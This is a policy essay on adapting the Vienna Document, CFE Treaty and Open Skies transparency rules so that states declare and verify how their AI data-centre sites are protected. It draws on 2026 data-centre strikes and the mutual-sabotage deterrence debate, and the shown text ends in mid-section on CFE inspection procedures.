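# Using European arms-control transparency tools to declare how AI sites are protected

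## Why a state might tell rivals how its AI sites are protected

An AI site is a data centre, or a campus of data centres, where a company or government trains advanced AI models or runs them at large scale. Owners protect these sites with measures ranging from fences and locked-down networks to air defence and underground halls. Most of this protection has an ordinary purpose, but a rival state that fears falling behind in AI may see it as preparation for breakout, a fast push to a decisive AI lead that nobody else can stop in time.

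A state that wants to calm this fear could tell its rivals what it has built and let them check. Governments in Europe and North America did something similar with their armies from the early 1990s, under the Vienna Document, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) and the Treaty on Open Skies. All three agreements later broke down. No government appears to have proposed a version for the protection of AI sites, so any account of how one would work is an extrapolation from the European record and a small literature on AI and deterrence.

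### What owners protect, and from whom

An AI site is built around halls of specialised chips, which need a constant and very large supply of electricity and cooling. Training may run for weeks or months. It produces a file of model weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

A protective measure is anything that makes a site harder to steal from, sabotage or strike. Owners use guards, staff vetting, networks with no outside connection and strict limits on access to the model weights to prevent theft. Many of these measures also work against saboteurs, such as hackers or employees trying to corrupt a training run or wreck the cooling. Defenses against air attack include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, underground construction, spare power and spreading the computing over many places.

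Air attack is the hardest of these to guard against. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, writes that data centres are vulnerable because they are very large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on each other, so damage to one part can stop the rest. They are also expensive to build and take a lot of labour to replace. Martin adds that some buildings serve both everyday cloud customers and AI training, which will matter for any scheme that has to decide which buildings count as AI sites.

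### Attacks and hardening in 2026

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AWS said that two centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in one of the company's cloud regions, and Iran confirmed that it had aimed at Amazon. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud providers. Fire-suppression systems also caused water damage. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites.

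The UAE was meanwhile building one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, a five-gigawatt campus in partnership with American companies. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, as a potential target and showed a map of where it supposedly stood. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reported that officials were likely to respond by splitting the planned 26-square-kilometre campus into a network of sites across the country. They were considering underground halls, drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. They were also looking at mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. These details came from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not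 establish how close the plan was to being final. G42, the Emirati firm that leads the project, said that work was going ahead as planned.

Data centres also became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex sites that together held all of the Russian internet company's operating supercomputers. On 14 October they hit a centre at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its two leading AI developers. State media had earlier described Balakovo as the future home of the country's biggest supercomputer, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, another Reuters report. Sberbank said its services were running normally. By then Russia's digital ministry was in talks with the military about protecting data centres, and an August decree by President Putin had allowed the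 state to take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

Each of these strikes took place in a war already under way, and none was an attempt to stop a breakout. Ukraine described its own as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites, and Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race. But the strikes matter a good deal for interpreting a fortified AI site. Before March 2026, a government that put missile interceptors beside a data centre would have had to explain why, whereas now it can cite the strikes in Abu Dhabi, Bahrain and Balakovo.

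### The case for leaving AI sites open to sabotage

The idea that protection itself could be provocative comes mostly from one argument. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if only one state had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might invent weapons so quickly that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist it. If the state instead lost control of the system, everybody would be in danger. They argue that rivals would respond to either prospect by sabotaging the project, covertly degrading a training run or, if that failed, physically damaging the infrastructure. A government that knew this would hesitate to make an outright grab for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as Mutual Assured Destruction.

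The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, a lead that a rival can normally tolerate. If research suddenly ran many times faster, that lead could become too large to close.

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) list the weaknesses: billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and a fragile supply of the best chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes burying data centres as slow and costly, and recommends that states reach understandings not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent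 is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. The paper also calls for transparency in the spirit of Open Skies, which is the closest the literature on AI deterrence comes to the European instruments.

By this argument, a buried hall is a problem for rivals whatever its owner intends, because it removes their means of stopping a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that if a state hardens its AI development and dismisses requests for transparency and negotiation, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider how to respond.

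The fullest of several critiques of MAIM is Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which lists seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence hold and finds that AI meets none of them clearly. For instance, a missile launch is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps, with no obvious point at which to strike. Rivals may also not see the progress at all. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's AI work is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents admit.

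These objections are serious, but Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer that thresholds can start vague and sharpen through dialogue, and that better transparency would improve visibility. A third objection, about credibility, seems to me harder to answer, because more dialogue does not remove it. Sabotaging a nuclear power's AI project could provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they ask whether Chinese leaders would run that risk to stop an American data centre. Those leaders might prefer the chance of American dominance to the chance of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had criticised MAIM earlier, argues more bluntly that the basic threat is not credible because neither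 country can carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American warning as evidence that deterrence works without precise red lines, since nobody has wanted to test what the United States would do if a cyberattack took down its power grid. But if that warning protects the grid, it presumably also protects the AI campus connected to it, and so deters the would-be saboteur.

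Wildeford and Delaney wrote that launching missiles at data centres was widely seen as unacceptable. That has become less true since the strikes of 2026, which included Ukrainian attacks on data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state. But Ukraine was in the fifth year of a full-scale war, so its attacks are weak evidence of whether China or the United States would strike first in peacetime over a training run.

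### Two readings of the same wall

If an owner puts a data hall under several metres of concrete and earth, the ordinary interpretation is that they want to keep out thieves, saboteurs and drones. In the UAE, for example, officials began to think about underground halls after a neighbour had bombed data centres on its territory and publicly threatened its flagship AI project, and customers and investors wanted reassurance. These concerns explain the officials' interest without any theory of superintelligence.

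On the other reading, the hall is there to make a breakout safe. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a leading AI power that moves its most advanced training underground, cuts the site off from outside networks, and refuses every request to discuss it. A rival would have to ask what the owner planned to do once nobody could interfere, and it would have limited time, since its chance to act might end when construction was finished.

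Almost any protective measure can be read in more than one way. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of mutual sabotage largely requires cybersecurity in the main AI projects to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. That balance seems hard to engineer. A network that stops a criminal gang today may, with a few improvements, stop a foreign intelligence service next year, and outsiders would hardly see the difference.

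Good cybersecurity can also make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet forms of sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

Some analysts think protecting AI sites makes conflict less likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an idea inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The usual nuclear example is the missile submarine. Because it could survive a surprise attack, neither side gained much by striking first or had to launch in a hurry for fear of losing its weapons. If AI works the same way, rivals would have little reason to bomb a well-protected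 site in a crisis.

I'm not sure which side is right, and the answer may depend on how fast a breakout would be, but the case for telling rivals about protection holds either way. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, an unexplained bunker could provoke an attack, so its owner has a strong reason to explain it. If Frelinger and Mueller are right, resilience is good for everyone, but a rival that misreads it may still panic during construction. The argument fails for a state that prefers to keep rivals uncertain and so would declare nothing. Wildeford and Delaney sketch that option for the United States, which would harden its sites, promise massive retaliation, and deliberately make it difficult for an enemy to judge the state of American AI or where to strike. They call this risky, but do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination.

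### What a transparency tool can do

Diplomats call agreed steps of this kind confidence-building measures. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines them as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally by means of transparency, notification and monitoring. For AI sites it helps to split monitoring in two, because looking at a building from above and walking through it are very different things to agree to. That makes four functions:

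- **Declare.** A state gives others information about its own forces or sites in an agreed format, for example the number of air-defence launchers at each campus.
- **Give notice.** It tells others in advance about a planned activity above an agreed size, such as the digging of an underground hall.
- **Observe from outside.** Others look from satellites, which need no permission, or from aircraft over the state's territory, which do.
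- **Inspect inside.** Foreign inspectors enter the site under agreed rules about what they may see.

The functions depend on each other. Rivals have little reason to trust a declaration they cannot check, and an analyst who has only a satellite image of a mound of earth must guess what it is. With both, the analyst can compare the mound with the owner's description. Advance notice lets a rival hear about a new hall from the owner before it spots the excavation. None of the four functions reveals a state's intentions, but they can make lying riskier. If someone finds a large bunker that a state left off a list it had promised to keep complete, the omission reveals something about the state's plans.

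Transparency is also different from a limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited how much protection each side could build, and the understandings not to fortify described in *Superintelligence Strategy* would do the same. A confidence-building measure lets a state bury every data hall it owns, as long as it says so. Declaring protection is a much smaller request than limiting it, and after the strikes of 2026 it is probably the only one of the two that a government in the Gulf or Russia would consider.

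States must also choose between a treaty and a politically binding document. A treaty creates obligations under international law, usually needs parliamentary approval (in the United States, by two thirds of the Senate), and normally contains rules for leaving. A politically binding document is a promise between governments that needs no ratification, so states can adopt and revise it faster. But breaking it does not violate international law, and the other states can respond only with protest, pressure or refusal to comply themselves. The faster form is appealing for AI because the technology may change more in a year than tanks did in twenty.

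The three European instruments combine these features differently.

The Vienna Document is a politically binding agreement among the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who range from Canada to Central Asia. It was first adopted in 1990 and last reissued in 2011. Members exchange data on their armed forces every year, announce large exercises in advance, and receive short visits and inspections. The agreement does not limit the size of their forces.

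The CFE Treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, capped the number of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters they could keep in Europe. Inspectors checked the numbers at sites that the host had declared and could not refuse to open. They could also ask to see places the host had not declared.

The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's whole territory. It did not limit weapons, and all members could obtain the images.

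Interest in checking AI sites is also growing. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre to develop verification technology, and that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The IFP is concerned with automated AI research, which takes place on the chips. The guards, concrete and interceptors around the chips are in some ways easier to verify, since much of this protection is visible and nobody has to look inside a computer.

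### A hypothetical campus

A hypothetical AI campus, owned by a hypothetical state, makes it easier to see what each instrument could and could not show. The campus draws one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a real project, has the same planned capacity and a price of $30 billion. The hypothetical campus has five protective measures, and the table gives two inferred readings of each.

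| Measure at the example campus | Ordinary reading | Breakout reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Double fences and armed guards | Keeps out intruders and thieves | Keeps out a rival's agents |
| 2. An anti-drone and air-defence battery | Answers attacks like those of 2026 | Defeats a limited strike meant to halt training |
| 3. One computing hall under reinforced concrete and earth | Saves the most valuable equipment | Lets a decisive training run survive bombing |
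| 4. Power for 30 days without the grid | Covers blackouts and damaged power lines | Keeps the chips running after a rival cuts the grid |
| 5. Isolated networks and strict access to model weights | Stops hackers and disloyal staff | Closes off quiet sabotage and hides progress |

Fences and guards would worry hardly anyone, since ordinary sites such as banks have them too. The buried hall and the reserve power are more sensitive, and their capacity matters more than their existence. A hall under concrete could hold a twentieth of the site's chips or half of them. A rival that knew the share could judge whether the campus could keep running after losing everything above ground. Declaring the share has a real drawback, because it would also interest an attacker.

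How much 30 days of power matters depends on how long a breakout would take, and published estimates differ widely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, but they attribute to one critic, David Abecassis, the view that it could happen within days to weeks. A month of fuel would be little more than a precaution against blackouts if the recursion took a year, but it would last the whole time if the recursion took three weeks.

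The state declares 40 such sites. At the price of Stargate UAE's first phase, they would cost about $1.2 trillion together, so only the largest AI powers could have close to that many. That many sites would also be hard to check. The European instruments gave each state a passive quota, the number of inspections or flights it had to accept in a year. A rival with only a handful of visits would have to choose which of the 40 campuses to see and rely on trust or satellite pictures for the rest.

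## The Vienna Document: yearly declarations, advance notice and visits

The Vienna Document grew out of earlier agreements to give notice of large military exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, with foreign observers optional. The Stockholm Document of 1986 was much stricter. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, states had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, invite observers above 17,000 troops, and accept inspections. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and weapons. Members of what became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.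 The last revision was modest. For example, an article on the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* lists among the improvements a standard accuracy for map co-ordinates and a request that inspectors take account of the host's public holidays.

The 2011 Vienna Document covers the military forces of its 57 members only within a set zone. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, a study for the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes this zone as all of Europe, including Russia as far as the Urals, plus Central Asia. The Document therefore covers an American brigade in Germany but not one in Texas, and China is not a member. Even if the members added data centres to it, the big American and Chinese campuses would fall outside its scope. An AI version would have to be a new agreement that borrows the Document's rules.

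### What members declare each year

Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, each member sends the others a data file by 15 December, showing its forces as they will stand on 1 January. For every combat brigade or regiment in the zone, paragraph 10 requires the unit's name and the headquarters above it, whether it is active, its location to the nearest 10 seconds of latitude and longitude (300 metres or less on the ground), its authorised peacetime strength, and its numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles, heavy guns and other major weapons. Combat aircraft units are listed separately. The member also states how many evaluation visits, which are short visits to check this data, it must accept in the coming year, based on its number of units.

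The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) notes that the Document mainly covers ground forces. Its weapon categories also exclude air-defence missiles, so the battery at the example campus would go unreported even if the army owned it.

Members also exchange their defence plans for the coming years, and this is the part of the Document closest to the subject of protection. Paragraph 15.2.5 covers major military construction programmes that are under way or about to start. A defence ministry with a large programme of underground command posts would have to mention it, but not how thick the concrete is. A company's underground computing hall would not be covered, because the construction is not military. It is less clear whether the hall would be covered if the army paid for it or dug it, and an AI version of the Document would need to settle this in its first paragraph.

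Any member can ask another to clarify its plans. The information exchange has been fairly durable. The Arms Control Association found that electronic data exchanges continued after many states stopped hosting inspections in 2020, and even after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Notice, observers and the exemption for surprise exercises

A member must notify all the others at least 42 days before an exercise that will involve at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns. It must invite observers if the exercise will involve at least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns. For landings from the sea or air, the observer threshold is 3,500 troops. By 15 November each year, members circulate a calendar of the notifiable exercises they plan for the following year.

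These thresholds are lower than those of 1975, but armies have shrunk even more. In its 2010 article *A new start for the Vienna Document*, the OSCE acknowledged that modern exercises normally stay below the notification level. It added that the "dangerous force deployments" before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had not required an invitation to observers. States can therefore follow the rules and still give no notice of most exercises.

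The rules also contain a large exemption. Under paragraph 41, a state that starts an exercise without warning its own troops only has to notify other states when the exercise begins. Under paragraph 58, it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption exists because commanders test readiness by surprise, and six weeks of notice would ruin the test. The Stockholm Document already had the same exception to advance notice. But together the two paragraphs allow a government to assemble, say, 20,000 soldiers near a border, tell its neighbours that morning, and send the troops home three days later without any foreign observer having seen them. Western governments later accused Russia of relying on this exemption.

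Paragraph 16 lets a member ask for an explanation if it is worried by another's unannounced military activity, provided the activity is unusual, militarily significant and outside normal bases. The other member must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the member that asked, it can call a meeting with the other or with all members. Paragraph 17 covers accidents, such as an aircraft straying over a border, and gives each member a contact point for explaining them quickly.

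Paragraph 18 lets a government invite foreign officers to visit in order to dispel concerns about its military activities. Shakirov records that Ukraine was the first to use it, in March 2014, and that armed men kept the visitors out of Crimea. An invitation is useful only if the host controls the place to be visited, which matters for AI too because a government may not control what happens on a private company's site.

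Members with combat aircraft also open one air base of their choice to the others every five years. A similar visit to an AI site would be a showcase, and probably the easiest measure to get a reluctant government to accept.

### Two kinds of check

The Document provides for inspections and evaluation visits, which have different purposes. Inspectors check whether a notifiable military activity is taking place in an area. A team of up to four can arrive at short notice and inspect for 48 hours from the ground, the air or both. But a member has to accept only three inspections a year, and only one from any one state. Paragraph 81 also excludes a good deal from inspection, including military and other defence installations.

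In an evaluation visit, up to three officers spend at most 12 hours at one declared unit, after about five days' notice, and compare what they find with the yearly data. Each member must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has declared, or part of 60, up to 15 visits. Paragraph 128 lets the host keep visitors away from sensitive points, meaning equipment, structures or places it wants to protect.

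A host state can also avoid or delay visits by pleading force majeure (circumstances outside its control), and no body has the power to rule on whether the claim is genuine. It can also declare a unit unavailable for evaluation up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total.

These restrictions were tolerable for armies because what mattered most, such as a regiment's tanks, was out in the open. They would limit inspectors much more at an AI site. If a new agreement copied paragraph 81 word for word, the owner could class the air-defence battery and the buried hall as defence installations, and inspectors would see only the fence and the car park. The CFE Treaty dealt with access to hardened structures in more detail.

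### Miotto's proposal for military AI

Some work on AI already builds on the Document, although not on this part of it. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) argues that states inside and outside the OSCE region should draw on the Document's rules to make military AI more transparent. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that members will amend the Document soon, given the war in Ukraine, so he proposes voluntary measures modelled on it.

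He thinks four kinds are feasible. States could add AI to the defence plans they exchange, with figures for budgets and research and a description of any new doctrine. They could discuss those plans at existing meetings, such as the seminar where chiefs of defence compare doctrines. If an AI-guided drone strayed over a border, they could use the paragraph 17 contact points to explain the incident and log it in a shared repository. They could also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another, as paragraph 31 already requires for new types of major weapon. He leaves out observing military activities because states would probably find it too intrusive.

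Miotto prefers hardware to software because a state will not admit the flaws in its AI to an adversary, since that would reveal gaps in its military effectiveness. Even if a state were willing, nobody has a dependable way to verify that such software behaves as intended. If a country flies AI-piloted surveillance drones along its border, he suggests, its neighbours may care more about why the drones are there, and whether they signal a change of posture, than about how well they navigate. His evidence comes partly from cyber security, where research suggests that even unfriendly states will exchange doctrines and describe how their cyber forces are organised, but will not let each other watch exercises. OSCE members adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016.

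This argument carries over quite well to protective measures, because an owner can describe its concrete, fuel tanks and missile launchers without revealing anything about its models. The analogy is weaker on the neighbours' motives. A state that fears a breakout does care how good the software is, because it wants to know whether the decisive run has begun. A hardware declaration can only show whether the owner is making itself harder to stop.

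Miotto's case also leaves out several things that a scheme for civilian data centres would need. He considers only narrow AI, meaning programs for specific tasks such as recognising images, and only in the types of weapon that the Document covers. This excludes warships, nuclear command systems and the buildings where companies train general-purpose models. He treats artificial general intelligence as strictly hypothetical, but the fear of breakout is about that kind of system. His recommendations include no inspections or evaluation visits, so nobody would check what a state declared. He also does not need to consider private owners, because a defence ministry can report on its own tanks. For a data centre, the government would first have to oblige a company, by law or contract, to provide the figures and admit inspectors.

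States have also long disagreed about voluntary measures. At a 2019 meeting recorded in the OSCE's *928th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2019), the American delegation argued that such measures "are almost certainly not going to be implemented by all, or equally". Russia responded by listing occasions on which it had voluntarily told others about exercises below the thresholds. Both points can be true. A voluntary notice gives real information about the exercise it describes, but the absence of a notice reveals nothing, because no state was obliged to give one. For AI sites, this limitation matters more than the information gained, because rivals most fear the bunkers that are not declared.

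Governments have not gone much further than the researchers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, found growing support for such measures but no advanced multilateral discussion of what they would look like. The sample form below is therefore an illustration of how the Vienna rules might be adapted to AI sites, and its figures are invented.

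### A one-page declaration for the example campus

The form follows the Document's calendar, so the government files it by 15 December for the position on 1 January. Each of the campus's five protective measures has its own line. The right-hand column, which is not part of the form, gives an estimate of what three visitors could confirm in a 12-hour visit without entering the computing halls.

| Line | Declared position on 1 January | What a one-day visit could confirm |
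|---|---|---|
| Site | Example campus; private operator; active; co-ordinates to the nearest 10 seconds; one gigawatt | All of it, and satellites could confirm most |
| 1. Fences and guards | Double fence; 300 armed guards, all company staff, no soldiers | The fence, and the guards on duty that day |
| 2. Air defence | One battery under army command; four launchers, for use against drones and aircraft | Number and type of launchers on that day |
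| 3. Buried or reinforced halls | One computing hall under reinforced concrete and earth; holds less than a quarter of the site's chips | That the hall exists, and its approximate size |
| 4. Independent power | Generators and fuel for 30 days at full load | Generators and size of the fuel tanks |
| 5. Isolated networks | Training network has no outside connection; only approved staff can reach the model weights | Almost nothing |
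| Planned work | No new buried hall or air defence in the coming year | Whether preparations for work have begun |
| National total | 40 declared AI sites; one evaluation visit owed | Only by comparison with satellite images of the whole country |

The declaration's entry on power is easier to check than it looks. One gigawatt for 30 days is 720 million kilowatt-hours. A diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a campus that relied on diesel would need around 180 million litres, stored in a tank farm like an oil terminal's. A visitor could tell 30 days of fuel from three by measuring the tanks, and so could an analyst with a good satellite image. Gas from a dedicated pipeline would be harder to assess, because the reserve would depend on someone else's storage.

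Line 3 is the most likely to cause arguments. Attackers as well as worried rivals would want to know the share of chips under cover, so the form gives only a range, here "less than a quarter", which is precise enough for the rivals. Confirming it would mean going inside or trusting the owner's floor plan, and under a rule like paragraph 128 the owner could refuse.

Visitors can easily count air-defence launchers, but launchers, unlike buried halls, can be moved. With five days' warning, an owner could drive several away before a visit and bring them back afterwards. That is tolerable if the declaration sets a ceiling on launchers for the year and other states can watch the site by satellite between visits.

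Line 5, which declares that a network has no outside connection, may not be worth including. A visitor cannot see whether this is true, and a host would be foolish to let a foreign officer test it. The line does have some value on the record, because if a leak later showed that the owner had lied, rivals would have reason to doubt the other lines. But listing it alongside checkable entries might give it more credit than it deserves, so the agreement should probably mark it as a statement that visitors will not evaluate.

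The state also has to decide which buildings to declare. The Vienna Document doesn't have this problem because armies are already organised into brigades and regiments. For data centres, the simplest test is probably electrical power, since outsiders can estimate it from substations and cooling equipment. A power threshold would include some large cloud centres that don't train AI models, but it seems better to declare those too than to argue over what each building does.

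### What would require 42 days' notice

A yearly declaration goes out of date quickly, so the agreement would also need advance notice of large changes. Starting to build a buried hall or moving air defences onto the campus should clearly count.

Giving notice of a buried hall takes the owner very little effort. By the time digging starts, engineers have spent months on the design and the company has hired contractors, so the government can easily tell others six weeks ahead. The notice could follow the Document's format for exercises, which covers the purpose, the dates and the forces involved. For a hall, the notice would give the reason for building it, the start and expected end of construction, the planned floor area and the band of chips it will hold.

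Six weeks' notice is harder to require for air defence. A battery can arrive in a day or two, and a government that has just received a threat, such as Iran's video naming Stargate UAE as a target, will not wait that long to deploy one. An agreement that forbade emergency deployments would collapse the first time somebody needed one, so it needs a provision like paragraph 41.

The danger is that this exemption would swallow the rule, as surprise exercises threatened to do in Europe. Three limits would help:

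- The exemption should apply to air defence only. Armies do have a good reason for surprise exercises, but nobody digs a hall under several metres of concrete on the spur of the moment.
- The owner should notify others within 48 hours of the battery's arrival and explain the threat it is responding to.
- If the battery stays longer than 30 days, the owner should accept an extra visit that does not count against the yearly quota. Paragraph 58 works on the same principle, since an unannounced exercise that runs beyond 72 hours becomes open to observers.

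Thresholds for reporting smaller changes should be low, given the record on exercises. Owners should report any new computing hall built to withstand explosives, however small, any added air-defence launcher, and any addition that gives a site another week of independent power. Changes in guard numbers matter less. The Arms Control Association notes that a member reports changes in the structure of its forces if they will last more than 21 days. A similar rule for guards would spare owners from reporting a few extra patrols during a presidential visit.

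The 48-hour question in paragraph 16 would have to cover activity at AI sites, because the Document applies it to military forces outside their normal bases. If a satellite picked up a deep excavation at the example campus that no notice mentioned, the rival could ask about it, and the owner would have to explain it within two days, for instance as a reservoir for cooling water. If the rival still had doubts, the owner could invite it to look, as paragraph 18 allows. If it was a reservoir, a visit would settle the matter in an afternoon. Two days is short compared with the months it takes to finish a hall, which should reassure a government worried that it will lose its chance to act once the roof is on.

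### How many visits 40 sites would need

The Document bases the number of evaluation visits on the number of declared units. If each AI site counts as one unit, the state's 40 sites fall below the threshold of 60, so it must accept one visit a year. If visitors choose at random, each site has a 2.5 per cent chance of being visited in a given year. At that rate, seeing all 40 would take 40 years.

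The number of visits depends on what counts as a unit. If every computing hall counted separately and each campus had six, the state would declare 240 units and have to accept four visits. But states could argue for years about what a hall is, so it is simpler to count sites and change the ratio of visits to sites.

What the ratio should be depends on what the visits are meant to catch. Suppose the state has declared *N* sites, *m* of the declarations are false, and visitors make *v* visits in a year to different sites chosen at random. If they always recognise a false declaration when they see one, their chance of catching at least one is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *v*) ÷ C(*N*, *v*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For 40 sites, of which four have false declarations, the results are:

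| Visits a year | Chance for any one site | Chance of reaching at least one of the four | Years to see all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 40 |
| 4 | 10% | 36% | 10 |
| 8 | 20% | 61% | 5 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 86% | about 3 |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 2 |

Eight visits a year looks like a sensible minimum. That is one visit for every five sites, twelve times the Vienna rate, and it covers the whole list in five years, the same interval as the air-base visits. It gives a better than even chance of catching a state that cheats at a tenth of its sites. If the state cheated at only one site, eight visits would still miss it four times out of five.

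In practice visitors would do better than this, because they would not choose sites at random. The Document recognises that national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, have a role in monitoring. A rival could compare the declarations with its images and visit the sites where the two seem not to match. But the calculation also optimistically assumes that visitors would recognise a false declaration in 12 hours without entering the halls. They probably would not recognise a false figure for the share of chips under cover.

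Who gets the visits matters as much as how many there are. The Document limits how many evaluation visits any one state can claim. A member that owes fewer than five need not accept more than one from the same state, and a member that owes five or more can limit each state to a fifth of the total. When a state owes only one visit, the first government to ask uses it up, and that could be a friend of the host with no wish to find anything. The OSCE's 2010 article describes a rush of inspections at the start of each year that used up the quota. A scheme for AI sites would therefore need to reserve part of the quota, perhaps half, for the rivals it is meant to reassure, and spread the visits over the year. A two-party agreement, for example between the United States and China, would not have the problem of other states using up the quota.

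European governments saw most of these faults in their own system. The 2010 article suggested more visits, spread over the calendar year, with more time and larger teams that could split in two. In October 2019, 32 states proposed a package that included what the American delegation called a modest increase in inspections and evaluations. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany presents proposals to the OSCE on adjusting the Vienna Document* (2019) described the aim as "more frequent and comprehensive inspections". Germany also wanted to bring alarm exercises under the Document. Any change needed every member's consent, and Russia refused to discuss changes while NATO kept up what Russia called a policy of containment. An AI agreement should probably start with the inspection quota it needs, because raising it later would require the consent of every member, including the one with the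 most to hide.

Money was another obstacle in Europe. Slovakia told the same meeting that members had spent several years cutting their budgets and staff for Vienna Document work. Money would hardly be an obstacle for states that can afford 40 such campuses, since eight visits by three people would cost less than a day's electricity at one campus.

The grounds for refusing a visit would also need tightening. An AI company would surely want to keep foreigners out during an important training run, so some allowance seems reasonable, but the 30 days that the Document allows when a unit is unavailable could be too long. If a breakout took only three weeks, an owner could start one on the first day and finish before the allowance ran out. The allowance should be shorter than the fastest breakout the parties take seriously, perhaps a week, and the owner should have to accept the postponed visit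 as soon as the allowance ends.

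## The CFE Treaty: inspections of declared sites and hardened shelters

The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* lists the treaty's limits for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 heavy artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Inspectors went to bases to count these weapons. A host could delay a visit to a declared site only for force majeure or because other teams were already inspecting.

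The treaty's limits on weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft are of little use for an AI agreement, because the example campus has none to count. The inspection rules are more promising, even though Russia stopped applying the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023. Those rules, agreed in 1990, set out in great detail how foreign officers could enter a guarded military site, establish one fact and learn little else.

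### One inspection, from notice to report

The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the timing of inspections almost to the hour. Each state gave the others a list of its units and depots that held the five kinds of weapon. A declared site was a base or other place with a clear boundary that contained at least one listed unit.

A government must give at least 36 hours' notice before its inspection team lands. The notice includes the airport, the inspectors' names and how many hours after landing the team will choose a site, but not the site itself. The host must acknowledge the notice within three hours. Inspectors come from lists of up to 400 people that states exchange in advance, and any state can strike any name from another's list.

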